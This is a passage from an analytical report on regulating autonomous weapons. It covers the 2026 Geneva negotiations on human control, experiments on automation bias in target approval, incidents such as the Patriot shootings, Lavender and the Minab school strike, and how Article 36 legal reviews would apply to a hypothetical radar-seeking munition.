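In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC also considered it necessary to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature and to ban weapons that target people. The July draft contained neither limit, although the December draft had included the first. The chair did not mention either limit when he explained his changes on 3 September.

The restriction to military objectives by nature would still allow attacks on military radars, but it would rule out attacks on a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops, an example given by the ICRC. The bus may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes, and a target profile based on its shape would match either way. The restriction would remove this common source of error without preventing the commander from attacking radars. However, the weapon can still mistake something else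 for a radar.

The proposed ban on targeting people would cover any autonomous weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC doubts that such weapons could be used in realistic fighting without significant risk to civilians or to wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police might use them or armed groups acquire them. Even to attack soldiers in an isolated trench, which a government might defend as a safe use, a commander would have to know that nobody there would surrender or be wounded before the strike. That is much harder to know than whether a radar is military.

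Human Rights Watch had noticed a related gap in an earlier draft, which required human judgement and control but did not explicitly prohibit weapons that inherently lack them. A weapon that no user could control might still fall under the separate prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, but an explicit ban would have spared investigators from having to establish that.

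The chair also removed a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully, with a small exception for training and countermeasures. The paragraph had appeared in the December draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025). The chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

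### Support for the word and support for limits

Whether a government uses the word "control" does not reliably show what limits it will accept. At the September preparatory meeting, Russia called human control important for ensuring compliance with humanitarian law, but wanted each state to decide its specific forms and methods. Under that approach, Russia could endorse the principle without changing any weapon.

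China told the expert group that human control should be a core element of the text, and that human judgement was part of control. It supported restoring the words "human judgment and control" but wanted to remove the references to the scale, duration and area of an operation. Limits on these three things are the main ones that reduce the danger of the radar munitions. China also wanted the text to confirm that control need not be constant.

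Israel disliked pairing human judgement with control, and emphasised the legal outcome. It argued that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it, and that the text should not require a human determination for each use. Under this approach, a state could satisfy the text by showing that its attacks were lawful, however it reached that result. But a lawful result can be luck. If the radar munitions happen to find four isolated radars, the result does not show that anyone knew what they might have hit instead.

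The United States rejected the word "control" in March but proposed firmer wording than the chair's on limiting civilian harm. A treaty that combined the US duty to limit harm with a firm requirement to keep a means of stopping the weapon would restrict commanders more than Russia's version of human control would.

### The November 2026 review conference

The convention's members had to decide in November what to do with the group's report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. Austria had warned that another mandate only for discussion would not resolve the outstanding issues.

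The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. The United States and Russia were among those that opposed a treaty mandate. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. The expert group instead received a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

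A bloc of seven states had led the push for a binding protocol: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, dates from the middle of the conference. Jurist described these 98 states more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

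Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the new mandate "a significant step forward" in a press release that Ziegler reproduced. The ICRC regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as diluted and said it would delay prohibitions on autonomous weapons that target people.

The Swiss have a point, because the group previously had to formulate elements of an instrument and must now draft the instrument itself. But the consensus rule has not changed, so the United States or Russia could still insist in 2028 that the result be non-binding. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere without them, but it would not bind the states that stayed out. Russia has already called discussions in other forums counterproductive.

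### American and Chinese statements on military AI

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

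Without a joint text, it is unclear whether the two governments agreed to the same thing. The commander who releases the radar munitions is plainly involved in a military decision, which would satisfy Bessent's version. The Chinese version sounds stricter, and the munitions might not meet it, because they have no recall link and nobody can stop them during their 40-minute search. But China told the Geneva group two months earlier that human control need not be constant, so it might accept the munitions too.

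## Whether people who supervise targeting systems control them

Several definitions, including those in the Pentagon's directive and the Geneva characterization, depend on a person's approval and on the assumption that the person makes a real decision.

Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting trustworthy advice because it comes from a machine.

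### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which some of the aircraft's features were hidden and they had only 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

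Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people trust it more than no knowledge would. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised the rate by about 1.7 percentage points, and the rate was about 3.5 points higher in the harder rounds.

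This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it seems. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, when guessing would have given them 2.5. Participants who were guessing had good reason to take advice. The main measure also counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right.

The participants in the earlier study were members of the public, so Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from that study who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These figures seem to include rounds in which the advice was right. The estimates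 for rounds with wrong advice alone are 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The cadets also paid more attention to evidence of quality. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret because it appears to include people who had already given the correct answer and had nothing to change. The analysis covers 1,592 easier rounds from the public sample, close to the 1,560 or so expected if it included all the easier rounds with AI advice, so it probably didn't leave out those in which the person and the AI agreed.

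The cadets were future officers without targeting experience, and nobody's life depended on their answers. They were also better at the task, answering 77% of cases correctly during practice, against 52% for the public. The difference in automation bias remained after statistical adjustment for this gap, but the study cannot show that military training caused it. Neither experiment varied the number of cases a person handled or tested whether explanations helped.

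Participants in both studies also gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation usually sees the recommendation first, and may never form a separate view. Such officers could therefore do worse than the cadets did.

Real reviewers, however, know their work and have reasons to do it well. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four studies without it used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the others used online workers with no stake in the outcome. But experts may still relax if the software is usually right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made significantly more errors from automation bias with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy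 varied.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both men on board. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew saw a symbol on their radar screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The system sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself as friendly and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired.

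The crew followed the rules of engagement, but the criteria in the Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's descent towards its base happened to fit them. The aircraft's identification equipment probably had a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The battery could have asked for a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

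The army had trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had really been a missile. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence and that nobody faced charges or discipline.

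In April 2003, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Adding people to an approval process helps much less if they all make the same mistake.

In the Tornado case, a person in the loop made the final decision, but almost everything the crew knew about the target came from the system they were supposed to check. A minute might have been enough for that check if the crew had had a working radio link to someone who knew where the friendly aircraft were.

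### Lavender and the reported 20 seconds

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described Lavender, an AI-based system that the Israeli army had reportedly used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. Their report relied on six unnamed intelligence sources, as The Conversation noted. According to these sources, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. One source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. According to the extract in Longreads (2024), the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

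If those figures are right, checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, and some 3,700 of them were listed by mistake. The reported check would have caught few of these errors, because it tested only whether the target was male and so could not detect a man wrongly marked as a militant.

The army rejected the account in a statement to the Guardian, available in the AI Incident Database as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The army said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack, and that it used no AI system to identify terrorists. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and that its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm.

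Both accounts could be partly true, because the statement describes what the rules required and the sources described what people did. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports that reviews lasted only seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the outcome to how much confidence in a target Israel's commanders required before a strike. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the army's systems.

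The 20-second figure is therefore an allegation. But if the later account is right, longer reviews might not have changed much. An analyst can study a file for an hour and still approve a doubtful target if commanders have decided that weak evidence is enough.

### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

There is firmer evidence that the United States relied on AI for targeting in its 2026 war with Iran. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Maven, which contained Anthropic's Claude model, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder.

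That day, 28 February, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States, counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises the mission's findings along with a Bloomberg investigation, which relied on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to those people:

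- military records still labelled the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard;
- Maven included the site among its recommended targets;
- some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations;
- specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, says an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note never reached the targeting database. Sources cited in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. These accounts are compatible, because people kept an outdated record, the software may have passed the error on, and other people trusted the result.

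AI's exact role in the Iran school strike remains unsettled. Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not published them in late October. David Petraeus, a retired general, said that month that he believed a human had made the final decision. Bloomberg did not report that Maven had ordered or carried out the attack. Human approval would not have prevented the error if the approver relied on the same outdated record as the software.

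### Three minutes per target

A high volume of recommendations can turn approval into a formality. If a targeting program makes 200 recommendations during an officer's 10-hour shift, the officer has an average of at most 3 minutes for each, with no time left for breaks, discussion or a difficult case. At the 20 seconds per case reported for Lavender, the officer would finish all 200 in about 67 minutes.

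The law of armed conflict's rules on proportionality and precautions call for several checks before a strike, though the law sets no minimum time for them. For a building, a reviewer might have to check the age of the imagery, look for recent evidence of military use, estimate who will be inside at the time of the strike, and consider a smaller weapon or a different hour.

Suppose these checks take 15 minutes per target. One officer can then review 40 targets in a ten-hour shift, and a list of 1,000 targets needs 250 hours of work, or 25 officers for one shift. Armed forces can do much of this work before a war starts when the targets are buildings, but someone must check again shortly before the strike that nothing important has changed.

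Three minutes may be enough for the final decision if analysts have already done the checks and the officer only needs to read a clear summary. But the officer may assume the analysts checked the target, while the analysts assume the software did.

Armed forces often buy targeting software to reduce the number of people and hours that targeting takes. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the US 18th Airborne Corps, where about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Some of the 2,000 presumably did work that software does better, such as copying data between systems. But an army that removes so many people also removes some who might have noticed a mistake.

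### People also make mistakes without AI

People made deadly targeting errors long before Maven. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed 10 civilians, including seven children.

Sometimes people would do better to trust the machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that information. A rule that simply encouraged officers to override software more often could therefore lead to deaths.

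The evidence does not show that software is generally safer either. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported Pentagon data from 2024 showing that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The software may well have improved since then. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia had reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after Maven was introduced, but that alone does not show that Maven was the cause.

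The 2024 figures can also illustrate the benefit of a good reviewer. If the software misidentifies 40% of objects and an analyst misidentifies 16%, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same object 6.4% of the time. An analyst who accepts the software's answer leaves the error rate at 40%. In practice, bad weather affects both, so their errors would be partly related and the benefit would be smaller.

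### What makes approval a real decision

A reviewer needs some information from outside the system under review. The Patriot crew lacked it, and so, apparently, did whoever approved the Minab strike. Software can help, for example by warning that an image is five years old or that two databases conflict. After Minab, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). AI verification could catch outdated records, but staff who trusted Maven too much may do the same with the checking software.

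Displays and training affect how well people use that information. A display could ask for the reviewer's own judgement before it reveals the recommendation, as the experiments did, and show the reasons for doubt next to the reasons for attack. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Training should include false alarms and the system's error rates in the conditions where people will use it. Cadets responded to whether a system was well tested, but reviewers can do that only if somebody gives them the test results.

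Commanders must also limit the number of cases to what reviewers can check, and let reviewers refuse or postpone a strike without penalty. If checking a target takes 15 minutes and an officer has 3, commanders need more officers or fewer targets. This is feasible for planned attacks on buildings but often impossible for air defence, where real control has to come mostly from decisions made beforehand, such as narrowing the criteria and improving communication with friendly aircraft.

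An army can test whether its reviewers are really deciding by having supervisors occasionally insert a recommendation they know to be wrong, with safeguards to ensure that no strike follows, and count how often reviewers catch it. If reviewers approve 18 out of 20 of these wrong recommendations, the software is in effect selecting the targets, and officials should examine the system as closely as they would an autonomous weapon. A low rejection rate for ordinary recommendations would not be enough to show this, because the software may be good.

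## How definitions affect the legal review of weapons

By inserting wrong recommendations, commanders can find out how well people supervise a system already in use. Lawyers are supposed to examine a weapon much earlier. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon. (The campaign group Article 36 takes its name from this provision.)

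The provision does not contain the word "autonomous", so a state cannot avoid a review by calling a weapon "automated", the term Britain used for Phalanx. The definitions of "weapon, means or method of warfare" and "new" matter most.

### The duty to review

Parties to the protocol must review a weapon when they study, develop, acquire or adopt it, to determine whether its use would break the law "in some or all circumstances". They cannot field a weapon if its use would break the law in all circumstances, and they must restrict its use if it would do so only in some. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) suggests that a review can be light while engineers are only exploring an idea, but should become more intensive during development.

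A state that buys a finished weapon must do its own review, whatever the seller or another government has concluded. Britain reviews even equipment that other armed forces already use. A separate review makes sense for the radar munitions because the seller may have tested them in emptier terrain or against a different enemy's radars.

Reviewers must consider all the international law that binds their state, including human rights and environmental law, but need not consider ethics or cost. Some lawyers would also test weapons against the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience", phrases from an old provision called the Martens Clause. Such a test would count heavily against machines that target people. Buchan thinks state practice does not support a separate test, and treats the clause as a guide to interpreting other rules.

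More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 article that found fewer than 20 countries known to review new weapons. Others may review them without disclosing it, but many are probably in breach. The protocol does not require a standing committee, and even a commander with a legal adviser can carry out a review. Buchan doubts that this would work for complex AI, since a commander in the field may lack the technical knowledge and be unable to reach the engineers.

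### Why the United States reviews weapons

The United States has not joined the protocol, and told the Geneva group that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Pentagon policy nevertheless requires a legal review when the department acquires a weapon or weapon system. The United States has accepted many other rules on how to fight, so it has good reason to check whether it can use a weapon lawfully before buying it. Israel, also outside the protocol, has called reviews the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare.

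A semi-autonomous missile that is exempt from the Pentagon's senior review still needs this separate legal review.

The ICRC argues that states outside the protocol must also review weapons, because the Geneva Conventions oblige them to "ensure respect" for humanitarian law. Buchan agrees in part. On that basis, a state would have to check a weapon before fielding it, but not start at the study stage or consider other branches of law. If the American view is right, the US government could weaken its reviews without breaching any treaty. But membership of the protocol is a poor guide to how states review weapons in practice. According to a United Nations transcript, Ukraine's delegate said in September 2026 that some states outside the protocol have effective procedures and some parties have none.

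### Reviewing the radar munitions

A ministry's lawyers reviewing the six radar munitions would first have to settle what the review covers. The Netherlands and Switzerland hold that a review of a missile must consider a targeting sensor built into it. By the same reasoning, the lawyers should examine the munitions' receivers and classifier as well as the warhead.

Reviewers then look for rules that specifically forbid or restrict this kind of weapon. No treaty specifically bans munitions that search for radars, so most of the review concerns general rules, such as the ban on indiscriminate weapons.

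Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, not by every possible misuse. The human-set objective "destroy air-defence radars" omits the place, the duration and what else is nearby, so it does not adequately describe that use. Reviewers need something closer to "six munitions, over open country, searching up to 100 square kilometres for up to 40 minutes, against an enemy whose radar models we know".

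The lawyers should ask which radar models the target profile includes and who else operates them. If a civilian airport uses one of those models, the engineers may have to remove that model from the profile, or the lawyers may have to forbid launches near airports.

In this invented case, the classifier accepted 95% of the air-defence radars in its tests and wrongly accepted 1% of the civilian emitters, such as weather radars and radio masts. The lawyers should ask how many recordings the testers used, because if the 1% comes from 3 errors in 300 recordings, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. They should also ask why the classifier works. Buchan warns that if nobody can explain a good test result, compliance with the law may be "more luck than judgement".

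### One classifier in two places

As in the earlier example, the share of wrong targets also depends on what else is transmitting. Suppose two places each have 4 air-defence radars, but the second has many more civilian emitters. The figures below count every emitter the classifier would accept, even if there are more than the six munitions could hit.

| | 60 civilian emitters | 200 civilian emitters |
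|---|---|---|
| Radars selected, on average | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Civilian emitters selected, on average | 0.6 | 2 |
| Total selections | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Share that are wrong | 14% | 34% |

The objective, the munitions and the software are the same in both places. The law sets no maximum share of wrong selections, and an honest mistake alone does not make an attack unlawful. But a commander who expects a third of the selections to be civilian objects would find it very hard to show that the attack was directed at military objectives, or that the force took all feasible precautions. The 14% case is more arguable, and the answer may depend on whether the emitters are unattended weather stations or masts on hospital roofs. The lawyers could reasonably approve the munitions for the first place and forbid them in the second.

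The share of wrong selections also depends on the number of radars. If intelligence is mistaken and the first place contains only one radar, the munitions will select an average of 0.95 radars and 0.6 civilian emitters, so 39% of the selections will be wrong. If there are no radars, every selection will be wrong.

The lawyers can use this arithmetic to set conditions. For example, they could keep the expected share of wrong selections below 10% by allowing a launch only if recent intelligence confirms at least four radars and no more than 42 civilian emitters. They could also require engineers to lock the area and time limits into the software. But if the true rate of wrong acceptance is 2.9%, 31% of the selections will be wrong even in the place with 60 emitters, so the lawyers might insist on more testing before approving anything.

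Conditions of this kind are an accepted part of reviews. The ICRC's 2006 guide advises reviewers to attach them to an approval and include them in the rules of engagement or the weapon's operating procedures. Australia's 2024 guide allows reviewers to find a weapon "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations". Buchan gives the example of an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well in worse conditions. A reviewer could give commanders a checklist that reflects these limits.

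Even after lawyers approve the munitions, the commander has to count the emitters and judge the particular attack, and cannot do so knowing only that the munitions were approved. Buchan quotes the report of a 2023 meeting of experts, where participants stressed that users and their legal advisers must understand the conditions for which reviewers had assessed a weapon.

### Software that recommends targets

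In an earlier example, the same matching program ran at a headquarters and recommended a target to an officer, who pressed a button to fire. This arrangement falls outside the Geneva characterization because the officer decides to fire. Lawyers may still have to review the program, depending on what counts as a weapon or a means of warfare.

Buchan defines a weapon as an instrument for carrying out attacks. A "means" of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. On this reading, Israel's Lavender is a means of warfare because it helps people find targets, even though people make the final decisions. So is Gospel, an Israeli system that recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate is not a means of warfare. The headquarters program would need a review because it influences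 which transmitter the missile hits.

The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems, but not other means of warfare. A 1979 US Army regulation limits the components of a weapon system to those with "a direct injuring or damaging effect". Software that chooses a missile's target by ranking signals has no such effect, so American lawyers could review the missile without reviewing the software.

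It is not always clear what belongs to a weapon system. Buchan counts all of Iron Dome, Israel's air-defence system, as one weapon system because the chain from identifying a rocket to intercepting it is uninterrupted. The officer's button interrupts that chain at the headquarters. Without the button, the program would be part of a weapon system, and even a state that reviews only weapon systems would have to review it. If the Pentagon's lawyers adopted the CSIS proposal to count command software as an autonomous weapon, they could also have to review that software, at least where it selects and engages targets without a person.

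Buchan's approach is more sensible than the American one, because a wrong match does the same damage whether or not somebody pressed a button. However, the approach can become very broad. Buchan quotes a test under which a surveillance system needs a review if it processes information that people use in targeting. Under that test, a map of clinics would need a review if planners used it to choose targets, but not if drivers used it for navigation. Armed forces would have to notice when staff put ordinary software to a new use. Buchan similarly says that a state must review police surveillance software once it decides that the software would be useful in war.

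A review of such software should also cover how people will work with it. Lawyers could ask how many recommendations each officer will receive per hour and whether the display shows the age of the underlying records.

SIPRI's 2025 comparison of autonomous weapons and decision-support systems discusses the implications for Article 36 reviews. Among other policy responses, it considers including decision-support systems in existing international work on autonomous weapons.

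### When an update makes a weapon new

Engineers may change a weapon's software many times after the first review, and officials disagree about which changes require another one. Britain said in 2016 that it would review a system again after any change in its "use or capability". Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their time in service. Buchan thinks that Article 36 requires less, and that a weapon becomes new only when it changes materially. For example, software that defends a country's own networks would need a new review if engineers modified it to attack the enemy's networks, but a drone would not need one if engineers made it lighter to save fuel.

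Retraining is a harder case. Suppose developers retrain the radar classifier so that it accepts 98% of radars instead of 95%, but also 2% of civilian emitters instead of 1%. They might call this an improvement because the classifier recognises more radars. In the place with 200 civilian emitters, however, it will accept 3.9 radars and 4 civilian emitters on average. That is more targets than the six munitions can strike, and about half of their strikes will be aimed at civilian emitters. A lawyer who asked only whether the munitions' function had changed would miss this problem, because they still do the same job.

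The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS called for a review of changes with a "significant impact" on either the weapon's targeting functions or its anticipated effects. Stop Killer Robots wanted the group to delete "significant", fearing that states would interpret the word too permissively. In September, Britain preferred "material" because lawyers who review weapons know that term better.

If a rule required a new review after any change to a weapon, lawyers would have to look at every trivial correction, but a vague qualifier on "change" lets developers decide which of their own changes matter. Reviewers could reduce this problem by keeping a fixed set of recordings and requiring a new review whenever an update accepts more than 1% of the civilian emitters in the set as targets. Engineers could then apply the test themselves, although they would have to keep those recordings out of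 the training data.

This would not work for a munition that learns while it searches, because the munition could change materially between launch and impact. Lawyers would have to either approve limits on what it may learn or reject it.

Moving the munitions from the place with 60 civilian emitters to the one with 200 does not change their software. Under the British wording, a change in use alone requires another review. Buchan's standard is less clear in this case, although a state must also review new methods of warfare, meaning general ways of using weapons, such as drone swarm attacks. If the original approval limited the number of emitters, the commander would already know that the munitions were not approved for the second place.

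Buchan holds that a state must also reassess its weapons when its international obligations change. If the Geneva group's work in 2027 and 2028 leads to a binding protocol, the states that join would have to check their existing weapons against it. The definition of an autonomous weapon would then directly affect the review by determining which weapons the new rules covered.

### Reviewing functions instead of objectives

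In *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Copeland (2024) argues that the traditional method of review is insufficient for autonomous weapons. When lawyers review a rifle, they can check whether it is accurate enough to be aimed at a soldier and whether its bullets cause unnecessary suffering. The person who fires it applies the targeting rules later. With an autonomous weapon, software does some of what the shooter would have done, so Copeland wants reviewers to consider both the law on weapons and the targeting rules that apply to its autonomous functions.

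Applied to the radar munitions, this approach might give the following list:

| Function | Legal rule | What the lawyers would need |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a signal to the profile | Distinction, and checking that a target is military | Error rates from places like the intended one |
| Diving at the source | Proportionality | Limits on where commanders may use the munitions, because they cannot detect nearby civilians |
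| Continuing to search | Cancelling or suspending an attack when circumstances change | A recall link, or a search short enough to make changes unlikely |

The list shows that the munitions do not assess proportionality. A person must make the whole assessment before launch, and the approval should require it. Buchan reaches a similar conclusion through a more traditional argument. Commanders usually apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions because they know the situation best, but reviewers must still consider whether a weapon makes those rules harder to follow.

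Such a list is only possible if the lawyers know what the machine will do. They would not know this about the planning agent described earlier if its only instruction were to make sure friendly aircraft can cross safely. The lawyers cannot test tasks that nobody has listed, and "normal use" could mean almost anything. They could approve the agent if engineers confined its strikes to objects that match the radar profile, but they would be reviewing that task, not the general objective.

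Buchan suggests that when engineers cannot adequately explain or predict a system's behaviour, reviewers could allow only defensive use, require a stable environment or insist on direct human control. If none of these restrictions is possible or adequate, the state may have to reject the weapon. A human-set objective can therefore satisfy the US statutory definition of AI and still be too vague for lawyers to approve the weapon.

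The law sets no pass mark for any of these functions, so two competent reviewers could use the same list and test results and still disagree about whether 14% is acceptable.

### The Geneva text on reviews and testing

The December draft recommended that states review autonomous weapons, test them and train the people who use them. According to Reaching Critical Will, participants in a January consultation complained that these measures should be obligations. Human Rights Watch pointed out that many states are already obliged to conduct reviews, and objected to an introductory phrase that seemed to give the list less weight than the rest of the text.

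The paragraph on reviews used "must" by the time the expert group adopted its report on the evening of 4 September. Türkiye, which has not joined the protocol, recorded its understanding that each state would conduct reviews only in accordance with its own obligations (United Nations transcript). On that reading, the stronger verb does not create a duty for a state that had none.

Delegations also argued about how closely tests should resemble war. Australia, Mexico and Ukraine wanted the text to mention *realistic* simulations, and Ukraine's delegate said they must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain thought simulations unnecessary if a state could establish the weapon's performance by other means. Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security worried that deleting "variable" before "environments" would let a state test a weapon in a few places unlike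 those where it would be used. They suggested "representative and anticipated operational environments".

Their wording would help with the radar munitions. A classifier tested only in a desert could perform well there and still fail near a port, where ships, cranes and harbour offices all transmit. Simulations can help if engineers cannot test at a port, but they contain only the transmitters that the programmers thought to include. The best evidence would combine simulations with recordings from real ports.

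The July draft called for autonomous weapons to be adequately predictable and reliable, which the ICRC considered essential to meaningful human control. Some delegations objected that humanitarian law contains no such requirements. Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute replied that commanders cannot assess proportionality or take precautions unless they can foresee an attack's effects.

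Australia wanted the text to require only *adequate* predictability, enough to inform human judgement and keep the weapon's effects lawful. This is a sensible standard, because nobody can predict which emitters the radar munitions will select, but a commander can estimate how many selections will be wrong. Such an estimate may be adequate over empty country but not in a town.

The two institutes also proposed that states keep operational logs. Reviewers could use the logs to compare a weapon's performance in combat with its test results, and reopen the review if it made errors more often in combat. But the radar munitions destroy themselves, so they would have to transmit their records before impact.

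The chair later told a preparatory meeting that the adopted report included measures for various stages of a weapon's life. According to the United Nations transcript, he said these measures were based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

### Secret reviews by the buyer's own lawyers

Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that reviews, if states do them properly, are critical for keeping inherently unlawful weapons out of use. Reviews can also restrict weapons to circumstances in which they comply with the law predictably and reliably. Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders developed the case for reviews in a 2023 article. According to Buchan, who disagrees, they think AI-enabled weapons need continuous review throughout their lives. They also give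 the older example of a mortar, which lawyers can approve while recommending that troops not fire it at targets among civilians unless the military advantage outweighs the risk.

The best argument for legal reviews is that they happen before anyone gets hurt, while engineers can still change the design. SIPRI (2026) describes procurement as the phase in which armed forces specify how people and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews and seek assurance that a system works. A ministry can require access to test data and notice of every software update in the contract, and these terms are much easier to get before it has paid.

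Sanders and Copeland acknowledge that few states have an established practice of legal weapons reviews and that there is no standard method. Governments also tend to keep their reviews secret. Buchan accepts that national security can justify this secrecy, but reports that it leads to uneven standards and doubts about whether states conduct serious reviews at all. The Pentagon is similarly secretive about its separate senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*.

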